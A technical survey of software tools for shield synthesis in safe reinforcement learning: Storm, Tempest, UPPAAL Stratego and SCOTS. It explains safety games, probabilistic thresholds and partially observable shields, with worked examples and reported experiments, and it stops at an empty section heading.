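# Software tools for shield synthesis in reinforcement learning: Storm, Tempest, UPPAAL Stratego and SCOTS

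## What a shield synthesis tool has to compute

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns a task by trial and error. At each step the agent picks an action, and the environment returns an observation of its new state and a numerical reward. Over many attempts the agent develops a policy, a rule for choosing actions that is meant to earn as much reward as possible. To find out which actions earn reward, it must sometimes try actions whose consequences it does not yet know. This is called exploration, and it makes learning dangerous outside a simulator. For example, a delivery drone with no experience of buildings learns about collisions by crashing into them. A penalty for collisions helps, but Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) point out in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that it does not guarantee safety during or after training.

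A shield is a component that restricts or corrects the agent's actions so that a stated safety requirement holds on a model of the environment. Shield synthesis computes the shield automatically from the model and the requirement, normally before training starts, and does not use the reward. Storm, Tempest, UPPAAL Stratego and SCOTS are research tools that do all or a large part of this computation, and they all solve versions of the same problem.

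In *Shield Synthesis* (2015), Roderick Bloem and colleagues proposed shields for reactive systems, which are programs or circuits that respond continually to inputs, and tested their method on two hardware benchmarks. They thought it practical because a complex system tends to have few critical properties, which are fairly easy to write down. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues extended the idea to learning agents. Their paper appeared at the AAAI conference in 2018, and Könighofer and colleagues date shielded reinforcement learning from that year.

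Alshiekh and colleagues put the shield in one of two places. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of allowed actions before it chooses. A post-shield checks the action the agent has chosen and replaces it if it is unsafe. A pre-shield leaves the final choice with the agent, but it needs a learning algorithm that accepts a list of forbidden actions. Two standard algorithms, proximal policy optimization and deep Q-learning, have such versions. A post-shield works with any algorithm, even one that has already finished learning, but it can interfere with learning because the agent may credit a reward to the action it chose when the environment executed a different one. Könighofer and colleagues recommend assigning the reward to the executed action. Alshiekh and colleagues also considered either punishing the rejected action or giving it the same reward as its replacement. In both cases the final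 policy can still choose unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on after training.

The two terms have a second meaning in some of the literature. In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023) use "pre-shield" for a shield that is active during learning and "post-shield" for one added only after learning. They found that pre-shielding works better, but that result concerns when to switch the shield on. It doesn't show whether giving the agent a list of safe actions works better than replacing its unsafe ones.

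How much a shield helps depends on the task. Könighofer and colleagues trained an agent to deliver packages by drone in a small grid world. Their model assumed that a second drone was actively trying to collide with it. The agent with a pre-shield never violated the safety requirement and converged in a fraction of the time that an unshielded agent needed. The unshielded agent ended up with a similar reward, after many collisions. The task suited shielding because avoiding the other drone was the hard part, and the shield handled it. They also warn that a restrictive shield can slow learning, because an agent may need to see unsafe states to generalize well.

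### The safety game

A tool has to look beyond the next step to decide whether an action is safe. The standard method is a safety game between a controller (the agent together with its shield) and the environment. In each state, the controller picks an action, and the environment then picks the next state from those the model permits after that action. To win, the controller must avoid unsafe states forever, whatever the environment does.

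To solve the game, the tool starts with all the safe states and deletes every state that has no action guaranteed to keep the system within the remaining set. Deleting a state can leave other states without such an action, so the tool repeats the check until a round deletes nothing. In each remaining state, the shield then allows every action guaranteed to keep the system within the set.

In symbols, let F be the set of safe states, and let Post(s, a) be the set of states the environment can choose from when the controller takes action a in state s. One step of the elimination is:

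W₀ = F

Wᵢ₊₁ = { s ∈ Wᵢ : Post(s, a) ⊆ Wᵢ for at least one action a }

With finitely many states the process must end, at a set W that a further round leaves unchanged. Mathematicians call such a set a fixed point, and game theorists call this particular one the winning region. The shield follows directly:

Shield(s) = { a : Post(s, a) ⊆ W }, for every s in W

*Uppaal Coshy* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) gives essentially this pair of formulas for the cells of a grid, and *SCOTS* (Rungger and Zamani, 2016) gives them in the notation of control theory.

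A game with four states is enough to see it work. Only X is unsafe.

| State | Action | Possible next states | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | stay | A | allowed |
| A | go | A or B, as the environment chooses | allowed |
| B | left | A | allowed |
| B | right | C | blocked |
| C | every action | X | C deleted |

The elimination starts from {A, B, C}. The first round removes C because each of its actions leads to X. A stays, and so does B, because "left" leads to A. The second round checks A and B against {A, B} and removes nothing, so {A, B} is the winning region. A keeps both of its actions, but B keeps only "left" because "right" leads to a state that is no longer in the set.

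C is not itself an unsafe state, so a filter that blocked only the actions leading directly to X would have let the agent enter C, where no action is safe. "Go" stays available in A, although the environment may then move the agent to B, because B still has a way back. If B had offered only "right", the second round would have deleted B too, leaving only "stay" in A.

Alshiekh and colleagues give a more physical example, a hot-water tank that holds 100 liters. Water flows out at 0 to 1 liter per second and flows in at 1 to 2 liters per second while a valve is open. The tank must neither overflow nor run dry, and whenever the valve switches, it must keep its new setting for three seconds. Their shield blocks opening the valve when the level is above 93, because three seconds of maximum inflow with no outflow add 6 liters and the level must stay below 100. The three-second rule applies to a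 stretch of time rather than a single state, so they translate it into a small automaton that tracks recent valve movements and combine that with the model of the tank. The whole requirement can then again be expressed as avoiding certain states, and the resulting game has 602 states.

Könighofer and colleagues describe the same algorithm starting from the unsafe states. They repeatedly add states from which the environment can force its way into the growing set. With suitable bookkeeping, this takes time linear in the size of the game graph. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) gives the classical bound as the number of states times the number of actions. Each state takes little computation, but the number of states multiplies with every variable in the model. Ten variables with ten values each produce ten billion states.

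### Why one safe action per state is too few

Most controller synthesis produces a single action per state. That is enough for a controller, which needs only one good choice in each state. In the game above, "stay" in A is a perfect safety controller, even though it makes no progress.

A strategy that allows only one action per state would be useless as a shield. As a pre-shield it would leave the agent nothing to learn, and as a post-shield it would overwrite every other action, including harmless ones. A shield needs the most permissive strategy, which allows, in each state, every action after which safety can still be maintained. Alshiekh and colleagues call the corresponding property minimum interference. They prove that whenever their shield blocks an action, some environment consistent with the model and everything observed so far would make that action risky, whatever the agent did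 next.

Safety games are well suited to this. A most permissive strategy, where one exists, is unique and memoryless, which means that the allowed actions depend only on the current state. *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games* (2023) expresses all winning strategies as a single local prohibition on moves that leave the winning region. Other goals can lack a most permissive strategy. If the goal is to reach an exit eventually, a permissive strategy should allow waiting one step, since this does no harm, but a strategy that always allows waiting also allows waiting forever. David, Jensen and colleagues (2015), in *Uppaal Stratego*, accordingly list safety and time-bounded reachability as the objectives for which timed games have most permissive strategies.

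This requirement rules out some otherwise capable software. PRISM and its extension PRISM-games are long-established tools that can synthesize strategies for probabilistic models and games, but according to *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026), neither natively supports exporting strategies with several actions per state.

### Models of the environment

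The game above is deterministic. It assigns no probabilities to the environment's moves, so every possible move counts equally, however unlikely. This suits, for example, a drone that shares its airspace with another drone whose intentions are unknown. In a Markov decision process (MDP), the agent picks an action, which leads to each possible next state with a known probability, as when wind blows a drone off course on 5% of its moves.

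The choice between the two can determine whether a shield exists. Könighofer and colleagues model a drone in a grid cell next to a building. If it flies north, it reaches the next cell with probability p and hits the building with probability 1 − p. If the environment can instead choose the outcome freely, the MDP becomes a deterministic game, and no shield can guarantee the drone's safety from this cell because the environment can send it into the building whether it flies north or east. The MDP is more useful because a tool can compute the action risk for each action, which is the probability of reaching an unsafe state if the agent takes that action now and the safest actions afterwards. The user then decides how much risk to accept, but the guarantee is no longer absolute.

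A stochastic game is a model with chance and at least two players, some of whom may be hostile. An example is a robot that sometimes slips on a wet floor while another machine tries to catch it. *TEMPEST* (Pranger, Könighofer and colleagues, 2021) describes the analysis as worst case for hostile inputs and average case for random ones.

A timed game is played on an automaton with real-valued clocks, and the players choose both what to do and when to do it. David and colleagues give the example of several people sharing one newspaper. The environment decides how long each person spends on a section (between 10 and 11 minutes for one reader's sports pages), and the controller has to make sure everyone finishes in time. A hybrid system combines continuous change, given by differential equations, with discrete jumps. The standard example is a bouncing ball, whose height and speed change smoothly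 until it reaches the ground or a player hits it.

Timed games and hybrid systems have infinitely many states, so a tool cannot go through them one at a time. It needs an abstraction, a simpler and usually finite model that replaces the environment during synthesis, such as a grid over the possible heights and speeds of the ball. Even with an abstraction, it is undecidable which states can follow from which in hybrid systems with general nonlinear dynamics, so no algorithm can compute Post(s, a) exactly in every case, and tools have to estimate it.

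The guarantee holds only relative to the model, whatever kind of model is used. Alshiekh and colleagues built this into the rules of their game: if the real environment ever does something that the abstraction excludes, the controller wins, and the shield has no further requirements to meet. This convention is sensible because no algorithm can plan for behavior missing from its input. A shield can keep a drone out of every state that the model marks as a collision, but it can't reliably prevent a crash into a building missing from the map. Nor can it ensure that a vision system has classified an object correctly, an example given by Könighofer and colleagues.

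### Two ways of storing states

Explicit-state tools store each state and transition separately in memory. Hensel, Junges and colleagues (2020) use sparse matrices for this in *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm*, so memory use grows roughly in proportion to the number of transitions. Calculations on these matrices are fast, even when the model has no regular structure, but large models do not fit in memory.

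The alternative is a binary decision diagram (BDD), a compact graph that represents a set of states as a Boolean function. Each state becomes a string of bits, and the graph tests one bit at a time and stores repeated parts only once. In a model with 20 bits, or about a million states, the set of all states whose first bit is 0 takes 524,288 entries in a list but only one test in a diagram. A variant with numbers at its endpoints can also store probabilities. The space saved depends on how regular the model is, and the diagrams tend to grow during calculation, which is why Hensel and colleagues describe analysis on them as often slow.

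Neither representation was clearly better in their benchmarks. Of 96 problems, Storm's explicit engine solved 73 and its pure diagram engine solved 40. But the diagram engine did not support 42 of the problems, and only engines that used diagrams solved several of the others. SCOTS stores its models as BDDs, and Rungger and Zamani report that this saves memory but makes building the model considerably slower. Tempest computes its shields on explicit states, and Pranger and Könighofer give this as the reason it can handle only small state spaces.

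### Where the tools come from

The older tools were all originally built for purposes other than shielding. Storm comes from probabilistic model checking, which automatically calculates how likely a random system is to meet a requirement. A group at RWTH Aachen University released it as open source in 2017. According to Hensel and colleagues, Storm did not analyze stochastic games. Tempest, from Graz University of Technology, builds on Storm's code to add them, and producing shields was one of its purposes from the start.

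UPPAAL comes from research on timed automata, which are finite-state machines with clocks. David and colleagues developed UPPAAL Stratego at Aalborg University. The tool combines UPPAAL with two of its branches, UPPAAL Tiga for solving timed games and UPPAAL SMC for estimating probabilities by simulation, and adds a method that learns within the limits of a safe strategy. UPPAAL Coshy later extended the family to shields for hybrid systems.

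SCOTS is a control theory tool that Rungger and Zamani wrote at the Technical University of Munich for engineers who have a differential equation and want a controller that provably meets a specification. Although they write about controllers rather than shields, the output can serve as a shield when the specification is an invariant, which requires every visited state to lie in a given safe set. In that case, SCOTS retains every input that keeps the system inside the fixed point, so its output is a most permissive strategy on the grid.

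## Storm: shields from a probabilistic model checker

Storm is a general model checker for probabilistic systems and has no command for producing a shield. But for each state of an MDP, it can calculate the lowest achievable probability of reaching an unsafe state, and a short program can turn these probabilities into a shield. Researchers built probabilistic shields this way three years before Tempest appeared.

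### What the user writes

Storm reads models in the language of PRISM, the older tool mentioned above. This small model describes a drone that inspects a building from close by:

```
mdp
module drone
  s : [0..2] init 0;
  [inspect] s=0 -> 0.95 : (s'=0) + 0.05 : (s'=2);
  [land]    s=0 -> 1 : (s'=1);
  [wait]    s>0 -> 1 : (s'=s);
endmodule
label "crash" = s=2;
```

The first line declares that the model is an MDP. A module groups variables with the commands that change them. This one has a single variable, s, which starts at 0 and can be 0 (beside the building), 1 (landed) or 2 (crashed). Each command begins with an action name in square brackets, then gives the condition for taking the action and, after the arrow, the possible outcomes with their probabilities. The prime in s' marks the value after the step. The action "inspect" leaves the drone beside the building with probability 0.95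 and crashes it with probability 0.05, "land" always succeeds, and "wait" leaves a landed or crashed drone where it is. The last line names the state s=2.

The user also writes a property, in this case:

```
Pmin=? [ F "crash" ]
```

F means "at some point in the future", so the line specifies the minimum probability of ever crashing. The drone has two actions when s is 0, and the probability depends on how it chooses between them, so the user has to specify either the minimum or the maximum, as Storm's *Properties* page explains. The minimum is 0 because the drone can land at once, and the maximum is 1 because a drone that keeps inspecting will eventually crash. Writing F<=10 instead of F counts only crashes within the next ten steps.

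PRISM is one of several input formats that Storm accepts. JANI describes similar models in a JSON-based notation that other programs can easily read and write. Storm also accepts Petri nets, fault trees (diagrams of how component failures combine) and plain lists of transitions. In such a list, "inspect" takes two lines, "0 0 0 0.95" and "0 0 2 0.05". Each line gives the state, the choice number, the next state and the probability. These lists are convenient when another program generates the model. Version 1.13.0 added a binary format for them, called UMB (Storm, 2026).

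### Engines and supported models

The same model file works with several engines. The default engine is explicit, and another uses only diagrams. A hybrid engine stores the model as a diagram but switches to explicit storage for much of the numerical work. Another option builds the model as a diagram and then converts it to a sparse matrix. Storm has also had a portfolio engine since 2020, which picks a suitable engine based on features of the input, according to Storm's changelog. A shield needs a value for every state in which the agent might act, so the finished table of risks may be too large for memory even if a diagram engine can fit the model.

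Storm's list of supported models includes Markov chains in discrete and continuous time, MDPs, Markov automata (which add random delays to MDPs), models with unknown parameters, and partially observable models. It does not include stochastic games. According to Storm's *Releases* page, the program can read and build games written in the PRISM language, but model checking for them was not yet implemented. Version 1.10.0 added game building to Storm's Python library (Storm, 2025). The August announcement of version 1.14.0 lists a new optimization solver and changes to settings and file formats, but does not mention solving games (Storm, 2026).

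The gap is a little odd, because Storm's overview lists stochastic games among the problems its internal solvers can handle. Storm does not let users pose a safety question about a game and get an answer, but Tempest does. Support for games is limited in other tools too. *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification*, which reports on a 2023 comparison of quantitative verification tools, describes support for stochastic games and partially observable MDPs as "in its infancy".

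If a second drone shares the airspace and the user models its moves as free choices in an MDP, Pmin resolves every choice in favor of safety, including the second drone's. The result is the risk assuming that the second drone cooperates. To get a meaningful number, the user has to assign probabilities to the second drone's moves.

### From probabilities to a shield

Let V(s) be the minimum probability of reaching an unsafe state from state s, which is what Pmin returns. V is 1 in unsafe states. The action risk of a in s is the average of V over the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities:

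risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′), summed over all next states s′

In a safe state, V(s) is the smallest of these risks. For the drone beside the building, "land" has risk 0. "Inspect" has risk 0.05 · 1 + 0.95 · 0 = 0.05, because the drone crashes with probability 0.05 and can otherwise land safely on its next move. A shield with threshold λ allows the actions whose risk is low enough:

Shield(s) = { a : risk(s, a) ≤ λ }

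With λ = 0, this is the shield of the safety game, since an action has risk 0 exactly when every possible next state is in the winning region. The sizes of the positive probabilities then do not matter. Storm can therefore handle a hostile second drone if the user gives each of the drone's possible moves a positive probability and sets λ to 0. However, it cannot calculate a risk between 0 and 1 against an opponent that is trying to cause a crash.

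A threshold above zero has a practical problem. In some states even the safest action may exceed it, and the shield then blocks everything. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, introduced probabilistic shields for MDPs and avoided this by comparing each action with the safest one available. Their shield allows action a if

δ · risk(s, a) ≤ V(s)

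for a chosen δ between 0 and 1. With δ = 1 only the safest actions remain, and with δ = 0 the shield blocks nothing. The safest action always passes, so the agent is never stuck. But the rule puts no fixed limit on risk. With δ = 0.5, an agent whose safest action has a risk of 0.4 may also take one with a risk of 0.8. The drone beside the building, on the other hand, may not inspect at all unless δ is 0, because landing is perfectly safe and 0.05 is infinitely many times worse than nothing.

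### Pac-Man and the warehouse

Jansen and colleagues tested their shields on the arcade game Pac-Man, in which the player collects dots in a maze while ghosts chase them. They first watched the ghosts in small mazes and counted how often each took a given corridor, depending on roughly where the player was. These frequencies became the probabilities in the MDP. They left the dots out of the model, since dots affect the score but not the danger. For one maze this reduced the model from about 10⁵⁰ states to about 10¹².

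That was still far too many for Storm, so they limited the question to the next ten steps and computed the shield separately for each decision. Each calculation then covered only positions within ten steps, which involved roughly a million states. The short horizon was also justified because over an unlimited future the probability of getting caught is often 1 whatever the player does, which makes all actions look equally bad.

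They also calculated the risk from each ghost separately and combined the results as if the collisions were independent events. This greatly reduces the computation but can underestimate the combined risk, because each calculation uses the safest route past one ghost, and that route may lead straight into another.

The learning agent used a simple form of Q-learning and trained for 300 episodes:

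| Maze | Ghosts | Games won, no shield | Games won, shield | Average score, no shield | Average score, shield | Time to compute shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 4% | 84% | −360 | 535 | 10 minutes |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | 4% | 40% | −196 | 254 | 18 minutes |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | 1% | 7% | −221 | −41 | 1 hour |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | 0% | 0% | −129 | 340 | 5.5 hours |

The shield improved the score in every maze, but with three or four ghosts the player still almost never won. Jansen and colleagues attribute this to the ten-step horizon, which is too short to show that the ghosts are closing in from all sides. In a second experiment, a forklift in a warehouse had to avoid other forklifts. Shielding only the eight crossings nearest the exit raised the share of successful episodes from 16% to 71%, and shielding more locations added little. So a user can avoid much of the computation by shielding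 only the places where collisions are likely.

### What a threshold does not promise

Action risk assumes that the agent takes the safest actions afterwards, but a shield with a positive threshold does not require this. With λ = 0.05, the drone may inspect the building, and if it survives, it returns to the same state and may inspect again. After 20 inspections the probability of a crash is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, although each choice passed the 5% threshold. Jansen and colleagues warn that a sequence of bad choices may violate the requirement with high probability.

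The drone is the worst case. If every safe state offers at least one action within the threshold, an allowed action leads directly to an unsafe state with probability at most λ, so the probability of a violation within n steps is at most 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ. Keeping this bound below 5% over 20 steps requires a threshold of about 0.0026. Training often takes hundreds of thousands of steps, over which the bound is useless for any threshold that leaves the agent much freedom.

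Jansen and colleagues mention a stricter alternative, which calculates the risk by assuming that the agent takes the most dangerous actions afterwards. Storm can do this with Pmax. "Inspect" then has a risk of 1, so the shield blocks it. A threshold on this worst-case risk does limit the total risk, but the shield may block every action in some states or leave the agent too little room to learn.

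### How value iteration can understate risk

The thresholds above also assume that V is correct. The standard way to calculate it is value iteration, which starts with a value of 1 for unsafe states and 0 for all others. In each round, every safe state gets a new value computed from the old ones:

Vₖ₊₁(s) = min over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · Vₖ(s′)

After k rounds, the value of a state is the minimum probability of reaching an unsafe state within k steps. For a fixed horizon, like the ten steps in Pac-Man, the method is therefore exact after ten rounds, apart from rounding error. For an unlimited horizon, the values rise toward the true risk but may never reach it, so programs commonly stop when no value changes by more than a small tolerance.

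The value can still be far from the truth when it changes only slightly between rounds. For example, a drone in a holding pattern might have only one action. On each step it crashes with probability 0.0000001, lands with the same probability, and otherwise keeps circling. It must eventually do one or the other, and both are equally likely, so the true risk of a crash is 0.5. But the first round raises the value from 0 to only 0.0000001. With a tolerance of 0.000001, the program stops there and reports almost no risk.

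Because the iteration starts at 0 and stops early, this error always makes the values too low, so the shield may allow actions that it should block. Values that were too high would only make the shield too cautious.

Sound variants of value iteration also calculate an upper bound. One approach starts a second set of values at 1, lets them fall, and stops only when the two sets are close together. In the first example, a landed drone that waits forever would keep its upper value of 1, since each round copies the old value. The program therefore first finds all the states from which the agent can avoid danger with certainty and sets their values to 0. The upper values in the remaining states then converge to the true risk. A cautious shield would compare the upper values with the threshold.

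Storm lists the methods from *Sound Value Iteration* (Quatmann and Katoen, 2018) as substantially available in the released tool. Version 1.11.0 added another variant, guessing value iteration (Storm, 2025). For small models, Storm also has an `--exact` option, described in its user guide, which returns 1/6 where the default calculation returns 0.1666666667.

### When the agent cannot see the whole state

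The shields described so far require the agent's exact state. A robot with a short-range camera may only be able to narrow its location down to several places. The usual model for this is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the agent receives an observation that several states can share.

Carr, Jansen and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, computed shields for such models and attached them to deep reinforcement learning. Their shield keeps track of the belief support, the set of all states the agent could currently be in. After action a and observation z, the set B becomes

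B′ = { s′ : P(s′ | s, a) > 0 for some s in B, and z is possible in s′ }

The shield allows an action only if every belief support that could follow it is still winning. If the robot could be in either of two cells, and moving east from one of them leads into a trap, the shield blocks "east" even when the robot is almost certainly in the other cell.

Carr and colleagues required the agent to avoid bad states with certainty and to reach a goal state with probability 1. The second requirement keeps the agent out of dead ends, which are safe states from which it can no longer reach the goal. The shield does not guide the agent toward the goal, so the agent has to keep trying all the allowed actions to be sure of reaching it.

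These shields accept no risk, so repeated choices cannot add up to a violation as they did for the inspecting drone. The user also doesn't have to know any probabilities. If the requirement is only to avoid bad states, the model only needs to contain every transition that can really occur, and extra transitions just make the shield more cautious. For the combined requirement, the model must contain exactly the transitions that can really occur.

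They used Storm to connect the model, the belief tracking and the shield, and they passed the allowed actions to the learning library TF-Agents through its masking function, which removes forbidden actions from the agent's choice. They tested five learning algorithms on six small grid worlds. With an algorithm called REINFORCE, the average number of episodes with a violation, out of 5,000, was:

| Setting | During learning | After learning |
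|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield | 0 | 0 |
| Shield switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield phased out gradually | 27 | 5 |

The gradual version applied the shield with decreasing probability, and the agent seems to have learned most of its restrictions by the time the shield was gone. Five violations still occurred, so this approach suits tasks that can tolerate an occasional failure.

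Shields also sped up learning in most of the worlds. In a world with hidden traps, an agent acting at random crashed after about 12 steps without a shield, but reached the exit after about 47 steps with a shield. The benefit was small in a world where a robot has to escape a faster pursuer. There the shield rarely blocked actions, and those it did block would seldom have caused a collision. Even with the shield, an agent acting at random reached the exit only 8% of the time, so it had few rewards to learn from.

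Size is the main obstacle, since a model with n states can have up to 2ⁿ − 1 belief supports. In *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025) split the model into overlapping parts, such as the four quarters of a grid, and compute a shield for each. The agent may take an action only if all the shields allow it. For the trap world on a 10 × 10 grid, this cut the computation time from 598 seconds to 55. On a 20 × 20 grid, computing a single shield timed out, while computing the divided one took 1,605 seconds. The paper reports a gain of two orders of magnitude in the size of the environment, but among the models whose full size appears in its table of computation times, the gain is closer to a factor of five, from 10,368 states to 49,235.

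### From Storm's output to an action mask

A pre-shield passes its list of allowed actions to the learning algorithm as an action mask. With Storm, the user has to produce the mask, normally through stormpy, Storm's Python library. Storm has offered stormpy as a single pip package since version 1.11.0. The user's program builds the model, runs the Pmin query for all states, computes the action risks from the transition probabilities, and stores the allowed actions in a table.

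Connecting the table to the agent takes more care than computing it. Storm numbers the states, but the agent sees an image or a list of sensor readings, so the user has to write a function that maps each observation to a state of the model. An error in this function can make the shield look up the wrong state and allow a fatal action. The user also has to match the agent's actions to the model's. In the examples in Storm's user guide, the built model does not keep the action names, so the user has to tell Storm to keep them or work out which numbered choice is "land". Finally, the program needs rules for states in which every action exceeds the threshold and for observations that match no state in the model. Tempest's companion library, tempestpy, has ready-made wrappers for part of this work.

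*COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) also connects Storm to reinforcement learning. The tool trains an agent and then verifies the finished policy, but it does not restrict any action during training or afterwards. Starting from the initial state, it gets the neural network's chosen action, adds the possible next states to the model, and repeats this until the model covers every state the policy can reach. Because the policy fixes the action in each of these states, Storm can calculate the exact probability of failure. For a policy trained to cross a frozen lake, where the agent often slips sideways, the probability of falling into the water was 0.18.

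Checking a single policy also takes much less memory than computing a shield, which has to consider every action. In a collision-avoidance task on a 10 × 10 grid, the full MDP had about 119 million transitions, and Storm ran out of memory on a laptop with 8 GB. Under the trained policy, the model had 29 million transitions and the check succeeded, although building the model took most of an hour. On a 12 × 12 grid, the policy check failed too.

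The two methods can complement each other. After an agent has trained with a probabilistic shield, checking it in this way with the shield still in place would give the total probability of a violation. The shield's threshold does not determine this total because it applies only to single actions. The check could not prevent accidents during training.

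## Tempest: shields for stochastic games

Tempest is a fork of Storm developed at Graz University of Technology. It adds both algorithms for solving stochastic games and queries that return finished shields. According to Pranger and Könighofer, the developers regularly merge Storm's updates into Tempest.

### Players and coalitions

Tempest reads games in the language of PRISM-games. A model looks much like the MDP in the previous section, except that the file also assigns actions to players. Here a delivery drone has to get past a hostile one:

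```
smg
player shield
  [north], [south], [wait]
endplayer
player rival
  [block], [ram]
endplayer
module airspace
  s : [0..4] init 0;
  [north] s=0 -> 1 : (s'=1);
  [south] s=0 -> 1 : (s'=2);
  [block] (s=1 | s=2) -> 1 : (s'=0);
  [ram]   s=1 -> 0.2 : (s'=4) + 0.8 : (s'=3);
  [ram]   s=2 -> 0.6 : (s'=4) + 0.4 : (s'=3);
  [wait]  s>2 -> 1 : (s'=s);
endmodule
label "crash" = s=4;
```

The first line declares a stochastic multiplayer game. At a crossing (s=0), the delivery drone chooses the north corridor (s=1) or the south corridor (s=2). The rival then either rams the delivery drone or blocks the corridor, which sends the delivery drone back to the crossing. Ramming causes a crash with probability 0.2 in the wide north corridor and 0.6 in the narrow south one. If the delivery drone survives being rammed, it escapes permanently (s=3).

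The game is turn-based, so exactly one player chooses in each state. A user modeling two drones that move simultaneously has to put one move after the other. The cautious choice is to let the hostile drone move second, because it can then react to the agent's move.

The properties use rPATL, which Chen, Forejt and colleagues, in *PRISM-games*, describe as an extension of the logic ATL with operators for probabilities and rewards. A property names a coalition of players in double angle brackets:

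```
<<shield>> Pmin=? [ F "crash" ]
```

This query computes the lowest crash probability that the coalition can guarantee when all other players work against it. The result is 0.2, because the delivery drone can always choose the north corridor. With `<<shield, rival>>`, the two drones cooperate, as they would in a Storm MDP, and the result drops to 0 because the rival can keep blocking forever.

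### From a query to a lookup table

Pranger and colleagues extended this language with a prefix that requests a shield. Their example for a pre-shield is, in plain characters:

```
<PreSafety, γ=0.9> <<shield>> Pmax=? [ G<=14 !crash ]
```

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The exclamation mark means "not" and `G` means "at every point in time", so the expression in square brackets means that no crash happens within the next 14 steps. `Pmax=?` stands for the highest probability of meeting this requirement, and `<<shield>>` identifies the player who tries to maximise that probability against all other players. `PreSafety` specifies a pre-shield, and γ is its threshold.

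Tempest calculates a safety value for every action in every state. This is the highest probability of staying safe for the given number of steps if the agent takes that action now. It equals 1 minus the action risk, calculated against hostile opponents. The shield blocks every action whose safety value is below γ, so γ = 0.9 allows a crash probability of at most 0.1. Pranger and colleagues also explain the query in a loosely worded sentence that could be read as allowing a crash probability of 0.9, but their definition rules this out.

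The post-shield example has the same structure:

```
<PostSafety, λ=0.95> <<shield>> Pmax=? [ G<=14 !crash ]
```

`PostSafety` requests a post-shield, and its threshold λ is relative: the shield blocks an action if its safety value is smaller than λ times the best safety value in that state. (In the previous section, λ stood for a limit on risk.)

Both queries produce a text table with one line per state. Pranger and colleagues print excerpts from a warehouse model in which one robot has to avoid another. Two of the states look like this:

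| Position of the robot | Position of the other robot | Pre-shield: allowed actions and safety values | Post-shield: chosen action → executed action |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (4, 4) | east 1.0, south 1.0 | east → east, south → south |
| (1, 0) | (3, 4) | east 0.9, west 1.0 | east → west, west → west |

In the second state, the pre-shield allows the robot to move east, but the post-shield replaces this move with west, so the tables must come from different thresholds. The pre-shield used γ = 0.8, which a safety value of 0.9 passes. A post-shield with λ = 0.95 would replace "east", because 0.9 is less than 0.95 · 1.0. The two kinds of shield took equally long to compute, as expected, since they need the same safety values.

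### Absolute and relative thresholds

Suppose a state offers two actions with safety values 0.92 and 0.80. An absolute threshold of 0.9 allows only the first. A relative threshold of 0.85 puts the cut-off at 0.85 · 0.92 = 0.782 and allows both.

The difference matters more in states that are already dangerous. If the best safety value is 0.6, an absolute threshold of 0.9 allows no actions, so Pranger and Könighofer's 2026 version falls back on the safest ones available. A relative threshold always allows at least the best action. With a relative threshold of 0.85, the cut-off in this state is 0.51. At the crossing in the drone game, the safety values are 0.8 for north and 0.4 for south. Both fail an absolute threshold of 0.9, but a relative threshold of 0.85 allows north.

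A relative threshold puts no fixed limit on the risk of an action, but it does limit the additional risk. If best(s) is the highest safety value in state s, the condition value(s, a) ≥ λ · best(s) is the same as

risk(s, a) ≤ (1 − best(s)) + (1 − λ) · best(s)

The first term is the risk of the safest action, and the second is never more than 1 − λ. With λ = 0.85, an allowed action is therefore at most 15 percentage points riskier than the safest one.

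Tempest's rule compares safety values, whereas the relative rule that Jansen and colleagues used with Storm compares risks. Their rule blocked the building inspection with its 5% risk, but Tempest's rule allows it for any λ up to 0.95. Tempest's rule also hardly distinguishes between fairly safe actions. With λ = 0.95, actions with risks of 0.0001 and 0.04 both pass, although the second is 400 times as dangerous. A user who cares about such differences needs a λ very close to 1.

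### Shields that minimize a long-run average cost

A third keyword produces a shield that improves performance:

```
<Optimal> <<shield>> R{r}min=? [ S ]
```

R refers to a reward or cost, r is its name in the model, and S stands for the long-run average per step. The result is a post-shield that overrides the agent's choices to minimize the average cost. Pranger and colleagues call it an optimal shield.

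The user adds a cost for interference because a shield that minimized only a performance cost would take over whenever its own choice was even slightly better, leaving the agent little influence. *Shield Synthesis for AI* (Könighofer, 2019) describes a shield for traffic lights controlled by a neural network. The performance cost is the length of the longest queue at the junction, and the interference cost is 1 each time the shield interferes and 0 otherwise. Tempest can minimize a weighted sum of the two.

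The weight on interference determines how readily the shield overrides decisions. Suppose the longest queue averages 8 cars if the shield never interferes and 3 cars if it overrides one decision in four. With weight w, the average costs are 8 and 3 + w/4, so interfering is worthwhile when w is below 20.

An optimal shield does not guarantee safety in the sense that the other two do. If a collision is only one penalty in the sum, the shield may allow a few collisions to shorten queues. It suits problems like delay, where each step is harmless but repeated poor choices add up.

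### What PRISM-games can and cannot do instead

PRISM-games also calculates long-run averages, but according to Pranger and colleagues, only for games in which one of the players can reach every end component from every state with probability 1. An end component is a set of states in which the game can remain forever if the players choose suitable actions. A warehouse with a one-way ramp violates this condition, because a robot can drive around on either floor forever but cannot return to the upper floor once it has gone down. Tempest makes no such assumption about the structure of the game.

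PRISM-games can calculate the probabilities needed for safety shields, but it does not natively export strategies with several allowed actions per state. In other respects it covers more than Tempest. In *PRISM-games 3.0*, Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues added games in which players move simultaneously, and equilibria for players whose goals only partly conflict. *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* notes that the tools share an input language, so a user can check a number from Tempest by running the same model in another program.

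### The 2021 experiments

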